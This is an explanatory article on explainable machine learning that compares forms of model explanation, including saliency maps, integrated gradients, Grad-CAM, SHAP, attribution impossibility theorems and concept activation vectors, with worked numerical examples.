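# Forms of explanation for machine-learning models and how to compare them

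## What forms can an explanation of a model take, and why is the choice still open?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose its general structure, and a training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples. These models sort photographs, estimate a patient's risk of dying, score loan applications and write text. A person can inspect every number in a large model and still have no idea why a given input led to a given output, so people call such models black boxes.

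Interpretable machine learning, also called explainable AI or XAI, tries to explain to people what machine-learning models do. The form of an explanation is the kind of object the user receives, such as a photograph with some regions coloured in, a score, a tree, a curve or a paragraph of prose. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*, asked which form an interpretation of a black box should have, and left the question open. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, found no definition of interpretation that everyone accepts and adopted a very broad one that includes any insight into the data, the model or its output that a human can understand.

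### What there is to explain

*Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (Vlases and Morrison, 2026) defines a model as a function M that takes an input x and returns an output y = M(x). The input is a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel or a patient's age and heart rate. The output is often a list of scores, one for each possible answer. The paper defines an explanation technique as a second function, which takes both the input and the model and returns an explanation. These definitions fit nearly every case.

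A neural network computes its function in steps called layers. The first layer turns the features into a new list of numbers, the second layer works on that list, and so on, so that M(x) = g_L(… g_2(g_1(x))), where each g is one layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Some explanation techniques work on activations instead of the raw input, because a single pixel means little to a person.

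Many techniques also use the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes when one feature changes a little. For example, if a toy model with two features, a and b, has the score 2a + ab, the gradient for a is 2 + b. Raising a by one unit therefore adds 2 to the score when b is 0 and 7 when b is 5. The survey *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) explains that the gradient at a pixel in an image classifier estimates how sensitive the score is to that pixel.

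The toy model includes an interaction term, ab, which is a part of the two features' joint effect that their separate effects do not account for. Because of this term, how much a matters depends on the value of b. A local explanation gives a's importance for one input, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. A customer whose bank has refused a loan probably wants a local explanation, and a regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination wants a global one. Murdoch and colleagues call these prediction-level and dataset-level explanations, and they point out that local scores can carry much more information because interactions make a feature's importance vary from case to case.

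### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes, in its preprint version, a model of stroke risk that other researchers built from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The model consists of seven if-then rules, which a doctor can work through in her head. If the patient is over 60 and has paralysis on one side of the body, the risk of stroke within a year is 58.9%. Otherwise, if the patient has a cerebrovascular disorder, the risk is 47.8%, and so on down the list.

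The other example predicts deaths from pneumonia, using 46 features of 14,199 patients. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

where E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g is a fixed rescaling, β₀ is a constant, each f_j is the contribution of one feature and each f_ij that of a pair. Nobody could run this one mentally, but one can draw each single-feature term as a curve and read it alone. The researchers who did so discovered that the model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The data did contain that pattern: hospitals had given asthma patients aggressive care, and the care worked. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent those same patients to the back of the queue.

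The alternative is post hoc explanation, which extracts information from a finished model without changing it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argued that explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice, and that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable in the first place. Murdoch and colleagues largely agree, and prefer a readable model where it is accurate enough and relevant. But Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Researchers had made that claim for attention, a component of language models that weights some words over others, and later work cast doubt on it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of the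 field, also observe that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable-by-design version. Post hoc explanation is often the only option for those models.

### Five forms

The most familiar form is the saliency map, a heat map laid over one input. Each pixel or word receives an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the prediction, and the map displays these numbers as colours. It suits a user who wants to know where in the input the evidence lay, but it does not identify which property mattered there. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) uses the example of a golf ball, for which a map cannot show whether the model relied on the round shape or the dimples. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) adds that a highlight does not show whether a feature's presence or absence supported the answer.

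A concept score deals with that gap by measuring how sensitive a model's output is to a concept the user supplies. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of how the presence of stripes affects a model's "zebra" output. The score shows which of the supplied concepts mattered, but in this basic version, a concept that nobody thought to ask about gets no score.

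Hierarchical feature importance shows which features acted together, using a tree of nested feature groups with a score at each node. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) illustrates it with the phrase "not very good". The tree first joins "very" and "good" into a group with a strongly positive score. Adding "not" makes the score of the whole phrase negative, a reversal that a heat map with one number per word can't show.

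An importance curve plots the effect of one feature, such as age, on the prediction as the feature's value changes. It shows at which values the feature matters and whether it raises or lowers the prediction. A single importance number for age can't show whether risk rises steadily from birth or stays flat until 65 and then rises sharply. The best-known importance curves are partial dependence plots. *Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference*, a review for the social and health sciences, lists them among the ways to make a model's relationships visible.

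A textual explanation gives the reasons in ordinary language. The model may explain its own answer, called a self-explanation, or a second system may describe what the model's activations encode. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that free text can include information that is not in the input. However, Yamauchi (2026), in *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features*, found that earlier methods for image classifiers described what was visible in the picture, which may not be what drove the prediction.

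Bodria and colleagues also cover if-then rules, prototypes (typical examples of a class) and counterfactuals (similar inputs that receive a different answer), and Murdoch and colleagues mention the training examples that most influenced a prediction. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) instead groups formats by medium, into numerical, visual, textual and interactive. This is useful for designing an interface, but it groups the saliency map with the importance curve, although they are used to answer different questions.

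### One form, many algorithms

Different algorithms can produce the same form of explanation. Sun lists several families of algorithm that all give each word of the input a number. Some delete or mask words and measure how the output changes, some use gradients, some fit a simple stand-in model around the input, some use a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, and some read off attention weights. The results all appear on screen as words in stronger or weaker colour, so the user cannot tell which algorithm produced them, even though the algorithms can give the same word different numbers.

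The same calculation can also be presented as a heat map over one input or as something close to an importance curve. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, displays ordinary attribution scores in the second way, so that a user can follow how a feature's contribution changes across its range of values.

Surveys have often failed to distinguish how an explanation is generated from the form in which users see it. Bodria and colleagues sorted methods by the type of explanation they return, while *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) separates generation from presentation. The distinction matters a good deal when comparing forms. If people do badly with a heat map, it may be the wrong form for the task, or the numbers behind it may be wrong, and testing only one algorithm per form is not enough to determine which.

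### Three standards

Murdoch and colleagues proposed three standards for choosing an interpretation, which they call the predictive, descriptive, relevant framework.

Predictive accuracy is how well the model itself captures the relationships in the data. If it captures them poorly, we can learn little about the world from an explanation of the model. The average score is not enough to judge this, because a model tested on one hospital's patients may fail at another, and its errors may fall mostly on one group of people.

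Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, right or wrong. The pneumonia curves that showed asthma lowering the risk had high descriptive accuracy, even though acting on that pattern could have killed people.

Relevancy is whether an interpretation gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, and all four could be consistent with one another.

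The standards can conflict. Simple models are easier to describe accurately than complex ones, but they sometimes predict less accurately. Under this framework, a new method counts as an improvement if it does better on at least one standard without unduly harming the others. In post hoc work, the model is already finished and its predictive accuracy is fixed, so the choice of form depends on the other two standards. A form with one number per feature cannot express an interaction, however good the algorithm behind it, and this limits its descriptive accuracy. But a form that expresses everything may be useless to a busy doctor.

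Predictive accuracy is easy to measure, but descriptive accuracy and relevancy are not. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers instead rely on a few hand-picked interpretations that look reasonable.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can look reasonable and still mislead people about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. They list "descriptive accuracy" among the many other names for faithfulness.

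Murdoch and colleagues mention a classifier that illustrates the difference between faithful and plausible explanations. It appeared to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow in the picture. A heat map highlighting the snow would be faithful but seem odd to most people, while one highlighting the animal's ears and muzzle would seem far more sensible but be false. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind she could get.

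They argue that human opinion therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions does not establish it either. In the example they give, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would do better at their task, even though every highlight misreported what the model had relied on. Usefulness is still worth measuring, and Sun treats it as a third quality, utility, beside the other two, but it has to be measured separately.

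Textual explanations are the most likely to convince readers without being faithful, since fluent prose is persuasive even when it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues argued in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) that the way developers train language models makes the models' explanations more plausible at the expense of faithfulness. No form of explanation is perfectly faithful, though, because an explanation is shorter than the computation it describes and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

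### The question of 2019 and why it stayed open

Murdoch and colleagues listed the choice of a form of explanation as an open problem. They wrote that it is generally unclear "what format, or combination of formats, is best" for capturing a black box's behaviour in a given real-world problem. They named heat maps, feature hierarchies and influential training examples as candidates, but saw a gap between the simple information each one gives and what the model has learned. They doubted that any existing form could close this gap and said the field might need a new one.

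They also complained that researchers usually tried to make interpretations more relevant by inventing a new kind of output, then focused on that output and ignored which real problem it could solve. They considered solving a real problem with the method the strongest evidence of relevance, and a study with human subjects the next best.

Explainability research still proposes new methods far more often than it tests them with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed new methods and 11% included a user study. These figures are rough, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Feature attribution was the most popular class of method, and respondents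 named 16 different techniques within it. About half had chosen their technique because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. Most said that explanations had helped them, though people who find a tool useful are also more likely to answer a survey about it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes the incentive behind this pattern. A paper can be accepted for novelty alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

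The question, as put in 2019, may also have no single answer. Vlases and Morrison argue that each technique answers a structurally different question, so only some techniques can resolve a given user's uncertainty, and that users cannot be relied on to know which. They argue from premises, and call for studies to test how often users choose wrongly. Sun likewise concludes that no one form or metric will do for all tasks. This seems right, but one form may well be better than the others for a particular person making a particular decision, such as a doctor who could be given a heat map, a concept score or a paragraph to help her decide whether to trust one diagnosis.

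Moshkovitz and colleagues think deep learning is a poor guide to whether trying things out will produce good foundations for explainability. In deep learning, methods came first and theory is still catching up, but predictions improved measurably on benchmarks all along. They see no such clear signal of progress in explainability.

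## What does a saliency map tell a user?

A doctor who receives a heat map with a diagnosis sees how much each part of the scan contributed to the model's score. Different algorithms define "contributed" differently, so what she can conclude from the map depends on which algorithm produced it.

### The gradient and integrated gradients

The oldest definition of a saliency map is the gradient of the score for one class, say "pneumonia", with respect to the image's pixels. Many maps discard the sign and show only the size of the gradient, so the user cannot see whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Raw gradient maps also look noisy. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces this by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

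The gradient can be zero even for a feature that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The score therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would leave the feature blank, although the whole score came from it. This problem is called saturation.

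Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline input x′, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the model, i is the index of a feature, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is ½ and x changes by 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. The gradient of 0 at the input and the integrated gradient of 1 are both correct, because a small change to x at the input would not change the score, while moving x from 0 to 2 raised it by 1.

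Integrated gradients also satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the score for the input minus the score for the baseline. This is useful when the size of the score matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

The drawback is that the map now depends on the baseline. The formula multiplies by (x_i − x′_i), so against a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, even if the model recognised the object by its dark markings. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show the same effect in a table of numbers. One of their features has an average value of 2 and adds its value to the prediction, so in a typical case it contributes about 2 when measured from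 zero but about nothing when measured from its own average.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to justify integrated gradients by showing that it was the only method that satisfied a list of reasonable axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. But these axioms take the baseline as given, so the user still has to choose one.

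### Grad-CAM

Another weakness of some detailed pixel maps is that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" can look almost the same as the map for "dog". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) addresses this by computing the map at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels.

Their method applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter k produces a feature map A^k, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the last convolutional layers tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, and their grids still record where those things are. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight for class c, which is the average gradient of the class score y^c over the Z cells of the grid:

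α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class:

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, Grad-CAM produced a grid of just 14 × 14 cells. Software stretches this grid over the photograph, so the maps appear as soft blobs. They separate the cat from the dog well but cannot show fine detail.

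### Removing features and sharing the credit

A third approach is to remove part of the input and see how the score changes. The simplest version, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time. LIME, a popular alternative, switches off many random combinations of regions or words and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 methods of this kind, each defined by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it turns the measurements into a number per feature.

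The last choice matters because the effect of removing one feature depends on which others are present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by averaging. One adds the features one at a time, notes how much the score rises when feature i arrives, and takes the average over every possible order:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

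Sundararajan and colleagues compare Shapley values with their own method on a model whose score is the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂). The input is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The table adds the gradient and simple removal to their comparison.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 | Change in the score per small rise in the feature |
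| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | Share of the rise on a straight line from the baseline |
| Removing one feature | 1 | 1 | Loss when this feature alone goes back to zero |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | Average gain when the feature arrives, over both orders |

All four rows describe the same prediction correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between their own result and the Shapley result "somewhat subjective".

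*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three of these properties: they add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. But the proof takes the definition of "missing" as given. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so the software has to fill in values for them.

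SHAP's definition fills in a missing feature with values that are likely given the features that remain. In practice, software often draws the missing values as if the features were independent, which can produce impossible cases, such as a very tall adult with the weight of a child. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the two approaches give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent. Neither is clearly better. Using likely values can give a large attribution to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is correlated with one it does use.

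### What the colours leave out

A saliency map marks a region but not the property that mattered there, as the golf ball in the previous section showed. Higher resolution helps only a little. Selvaraju and colleagues admit that their coarse map locates a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat", so they multiplied it by a detailed pixel map. The combined image highlights the stripes, the pointed ears and the eyes, but the viewer still has to guess whether the stripes mattered for their colour, spacing or direction.

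Saliency maps also don't show how features combine. The toy model from the previous section has the score 2a + ab, which is 7 at a = 1 and b = 5. With a zero baseline, both integrated gradients and Shapley values give 4.5 to a and 2.5 to b, because they split the joint term ab equally. A second model with the score 4.5a + 0.5b has no interaction, yet it gets the same score and attributions for this input. Setting a to zero lowers the first model's score to 0 but the second model's score only to 2.5. A user who sees only the map cannot predict which will happen.

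People often use attributions to predict the effects of changes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help. A hospital wants to know whether its model would react to a watermark on an X-ray. They may naturally assume that a positive attribution means increasing the feature would raise the score, and that a zero attribution means changing it would make no difference.

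### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that both assumptions are unsafe for any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

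The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Suppose the feature is income, the baseline is 0 and an applicant's income is 2. In model A, the score is half the income. In model B, the score equals the income up to 1.5 and then falls at the same rate. Both models score the applicant at 1 and the baseline at 0, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both. Yet earning a little more would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B.

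The general proof extends this trick. For any behaviour near the applicant's value, rising or falling, and any number φ, one can build a model that depends only on this feature, behaves as chosen near that value, and gives the feature an attribution of φ. Linearity reduces the problem to a single feature, and completeness makes the attribution equal to the score at the input minus the average score over the baseline. The chosen behaviour fixes the score at the input but does not restrict the model further away, where some of the baseline lies, so one can adjust the model there until the attribution equals φ. A rising model and a falling model built this way with the same φ have identical attributions but opposite behaviour near the applicant's value.

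Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a user who must choose between two hypotheses about the model after seeing only the attribution. Specificity is the chance that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she switches to the second when that is true, each measured on the worst-case model. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

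which is no better than she could do by tossing a coin.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as is usually true of a black image. The second is that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones that follow the chosen behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions. If the user already knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply and most methods give the right answer.

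The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. A user can reliably use it to tell whether a model reacts to small enough changes in a feature. In the saturation example, the gradient of 0 at x = 2 is therefore the right answer for someone who wants to know what a small change would do, even though it doesn't show where the score came from.

The theorem concerns a worst-case model, and trained networks may not resemble it, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close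 to guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it sounds, because the team tested single pixels and people look at regions. However, the theorem also extends to groups of features.

An alternative to attribution is to query the model directly. For example, a user may want to know whether an output moves by more than 1% when any of ten pixels changes by 5%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to catch over 90% of the cases where it does move that much, with no false alarms.

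Later work has looked at what else a user would need to know. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) measures an explanation by how much it narrows down the functions the model could be, and finds that common methods do this only if the user can already assume that the model is fairly simple or stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a theorem, checked by computer in the proof language Lean, about rankings of strongly correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, two training runs may produce equally accurate models that each rely on a different one. A ranking of the two features must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them, a problem that can be avoided by leaving such features unranked.

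### Why methods disagree

Users notice these differences when they run more than one method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with attributions. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. It bothered them when two methods picked different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs, though they did not expect the numbers to match. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

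The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so their rankings of the pixels were almost unrelated. But LIME and a version of SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored larger patches of the image. In 86% of responses to a separate survey about such conflicts, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

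Koenen and Wright reply that the methods disagree mostly because they measure different quantities. They generated data from known formulas, trained networks on it and compared the attributions with each feature's true effect. Each comparison covered 1,000 cases, so a method could score well even if it measured from a different baseline. With standard data preparation, most methods that estimate contributions tracked the true effects closely and largely agreed with one another. Plain gradients did not track the true effects, but were very good at separating features that mattered from those that did not.

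Feature rankings within a single case are unstable because they depend on the baseline. An important feature whose value equals its baseline gets an attribution near zero and ranks at the bottom, but with a different baseline it may rank at the top.

The earlier study's results fit this account. In its tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, which also estimates a contribution. The strong disagreements among the gradient-based methods were between those two pairs. However, Koenen and Wright's simulated data had no interactions or correlated features, and the methods' definitions diverge most when these are present. Their reply probably explains much of the disagreement in simple tables and less of it in images or text.

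Theoretical work has reached similar conclusions. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a simple function to the model and differ only in which region they fit and how they measure error. No method can be best for every region. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) finds that methods which obey the usual axioms tend to give similar attributions, so their agreement may reflect only the axioms they share. Sarpong and Commey want every published attribution to list the choices behind it, including the baseline and the treatment of missing features. That would help researchers, but a doctor looking at a heat map would still need someone to explain in familiar terms which question the map answers given those choices.

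### Why a husky, and why not a shih-tzu?

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies saliency maps by the user's question. Its taxonomy, first released in November 2025, has two axes. The first is the reference frame. A pointwise map addresses "why husky?", while a contrastive map addresses "why husky and not shih-tzu?". The second is granularity, or whether the question concerns a narrow class such as huskies or a broad group such as dogs. Fur texture may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. A user who doesn't know which question a map addresses can easily misread it.

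Existing algorithms can produce many of these maps with small changes. Grad-CAM, for instance, works for any quantity that has a gradient, so one can replace the husky score with the difference between the husky and shih-tzu scores.

The team devised four new measures of faithfulness, one each for contrasts between two classes, contrasts between a class and the rest of its group, whole groups, and contrasts between groups. Each is calculated by blacking out the most strongly coloured pixels and recording how the relevant probabilities change. The experiments covered four image classifiers and three datasets. Iterated integrated attributions, a method that integrates over several layers of the network, came first on all four measures in the main results. On a standard convolutional network and the ImageNet photographs, it scored 25.1 for contrasts between two classes, against 22.6 for Grad-CAM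 and 13.5 for integrated gradients. Some members of the team had invented iterated integrated attributions, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The taxonomy is more convincing than the experiments. The methods finished in nearly the same order on all four measures, so there is little reason to think that different questions need different algorithms. The team also used a map suited to each question, so it did not measure how badly an ordinary "why husky?" map would serve someone who wanted the contrast. It concludes from the higher group scores that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but each measure has its own formula and the scores are not on a common scale.

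### Language models and current uses

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to classifiers and also to models that caption pictures or answer questions about them, using the score of a word or an answer in place of a class score. The same substitution works for a modern language model, but such a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own score. Each map therefore explains one token. To understand a whole paragraph, a user needs either hundreds of maps or a single map for a combined score, which blurs the individual maps together.

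Most language models and many recent image models are transformers, which are built around attention. Early maps for image transformers combined the attention weights across layers. Nguyen and colleagues report that these weights alone can mislead, and that later methods add gradient information. In Elisha and colleagues' tests on image transformers, one method that adds gradients scored 18.5 for contrasts between two classes on ImageNet, compared with 14.7 for attention alone.

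The survey in the previous section found that attribution remains the most popular kind of explanation among practitioners, and medical imaging is one of the main places where people use saliency maps. Nguyen and colleagues describe uses in chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. In a study of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), attention-based maps marked the abnormal region better than Grad-CAM did, and doctors rated them more highly. In a study of glaucoma, the maps differed considerably from the regions that eye specialists had marked. A faithful map can look wrong to an expert, as with the snow behind the huskies, so these results alone don't show that the maps succeeded in the first study and failed in the second.

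## What does a concept activation vector tell a user?

A user can supply pictures of dimpled things and use a concept activation vector (CAV) to ask directly whether a model relied on a golf ball's dimples. The vector is a direction in one layer's activations that separates examples of the concept from other examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the CAV and testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for turning the vector into a score.

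### How the score is made

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" score. She collects photographs of striped things, which need not include zebras, and random photographs. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

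She then takes photographs of zebras and calculates, for each one, how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move a little way along v. This is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the layer's activations for photograph x, h is the rest of the network from that layer up to the zebra score, and ∇h is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. The dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

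In a toy network whose layer has only two activations, let v = (0.8, 0.6) and take four zebra photographs:

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.6 − 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 0.4 + 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.8 + 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.8 + 0.3 | −0.5 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the score is 3/4.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector and a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless direction. In one layer of a well-known network, this test removed the concept "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues instead compare a concept's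 scores with those of vectors trained only on random images.

### What the score leaves out

The score is the fraction of examples with a positive derivative, regardless of the derivative's size. If the last derivative in the table were −50 instead of −0.5, the score would still be 3/4, although the average derivative would fall from 0.575 to −11.8. A score of 0.9 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for 90% of the examples. It does not measure how much of a prediction the concept accounts for.

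Counting signs also makes the score unstable. A fifth photograph with the gradient (0.6, −0.8) would have a derivative of exactly zero. A different batch of random photographs would tilt v slightly, making that derivative slightly positive or negative and the score 4/5 or 3/5. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of the derivatives falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but that the variance of the score may not shrink at all because of such cases. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a tiny change in a derivative makes only a tiny change in the score. One version of this score can be read as the probability that the concept raises the model's output.

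The derivative is a gradient, so saturation affects it too. If the stripes in a photograph have already raised the zebra score to its maximum, the derivative is zero, and the photograph counts against the stripes concept even though the stripes produced the score.

### The user's own vocabulary

Users can test concepts that are not among the model's features or labels, and they get one number for a whole class instead of a map for each picture. In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for fire engines and that the concept "female" mattered for aprons, although neither network had been trained to recognise gender. Using only 30 pictures per concept from an image search, they also found that, of the concepts they tested, arms mattered most for dumbbells. This agreed with earlier work, in which a picture generated to show what a network had learned about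 dumbbells included an arm.

They also tested the score on networks whose reliance on the picture or the caption they could check. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across them, and the share of wrong captions differed for each network. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network would stay accurate only if it had relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched these results, while people who saw saliency maps of such networks could barely tell whether the picture or the caption mattered.

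In a medical example, the model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight. Heat maps could have marked the aneurysms in individual scans, but she would have had to work out the pattern across the class herself.

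The drawback is that someone has to think of the concepts, such as snow for the husky classifier, and find examples of them. The vector also represents whatever the examples have in common, even if that differs from the name the user gives it. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

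### Three ways a concept vector can mislead

The user has to choose a layer, and the answer can depend on that choice. Nicolson and colleagues proved that vectors from two different layers can have the same effect on every input only if the network between those layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly along the first vector's direction. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

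A concept's apparent effect on a class can depend on the layer tested. Researchers examined this with Elements, a collection they built of artificial pictures of coloured and textured shapes, in which they controlled which concepts defined each class. For one class, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the class score at one layer and lower it at the next. In a network trained on ImageNet photographs, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards at a late layer but not at earlier ones, although the linear classifiers recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested.

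Such conflicts occur in a sizeable minority of cases. The team gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score, which is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet. However, 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, which means that the effect in at least a quarter of the layers ran opposite to the effect in the rest.

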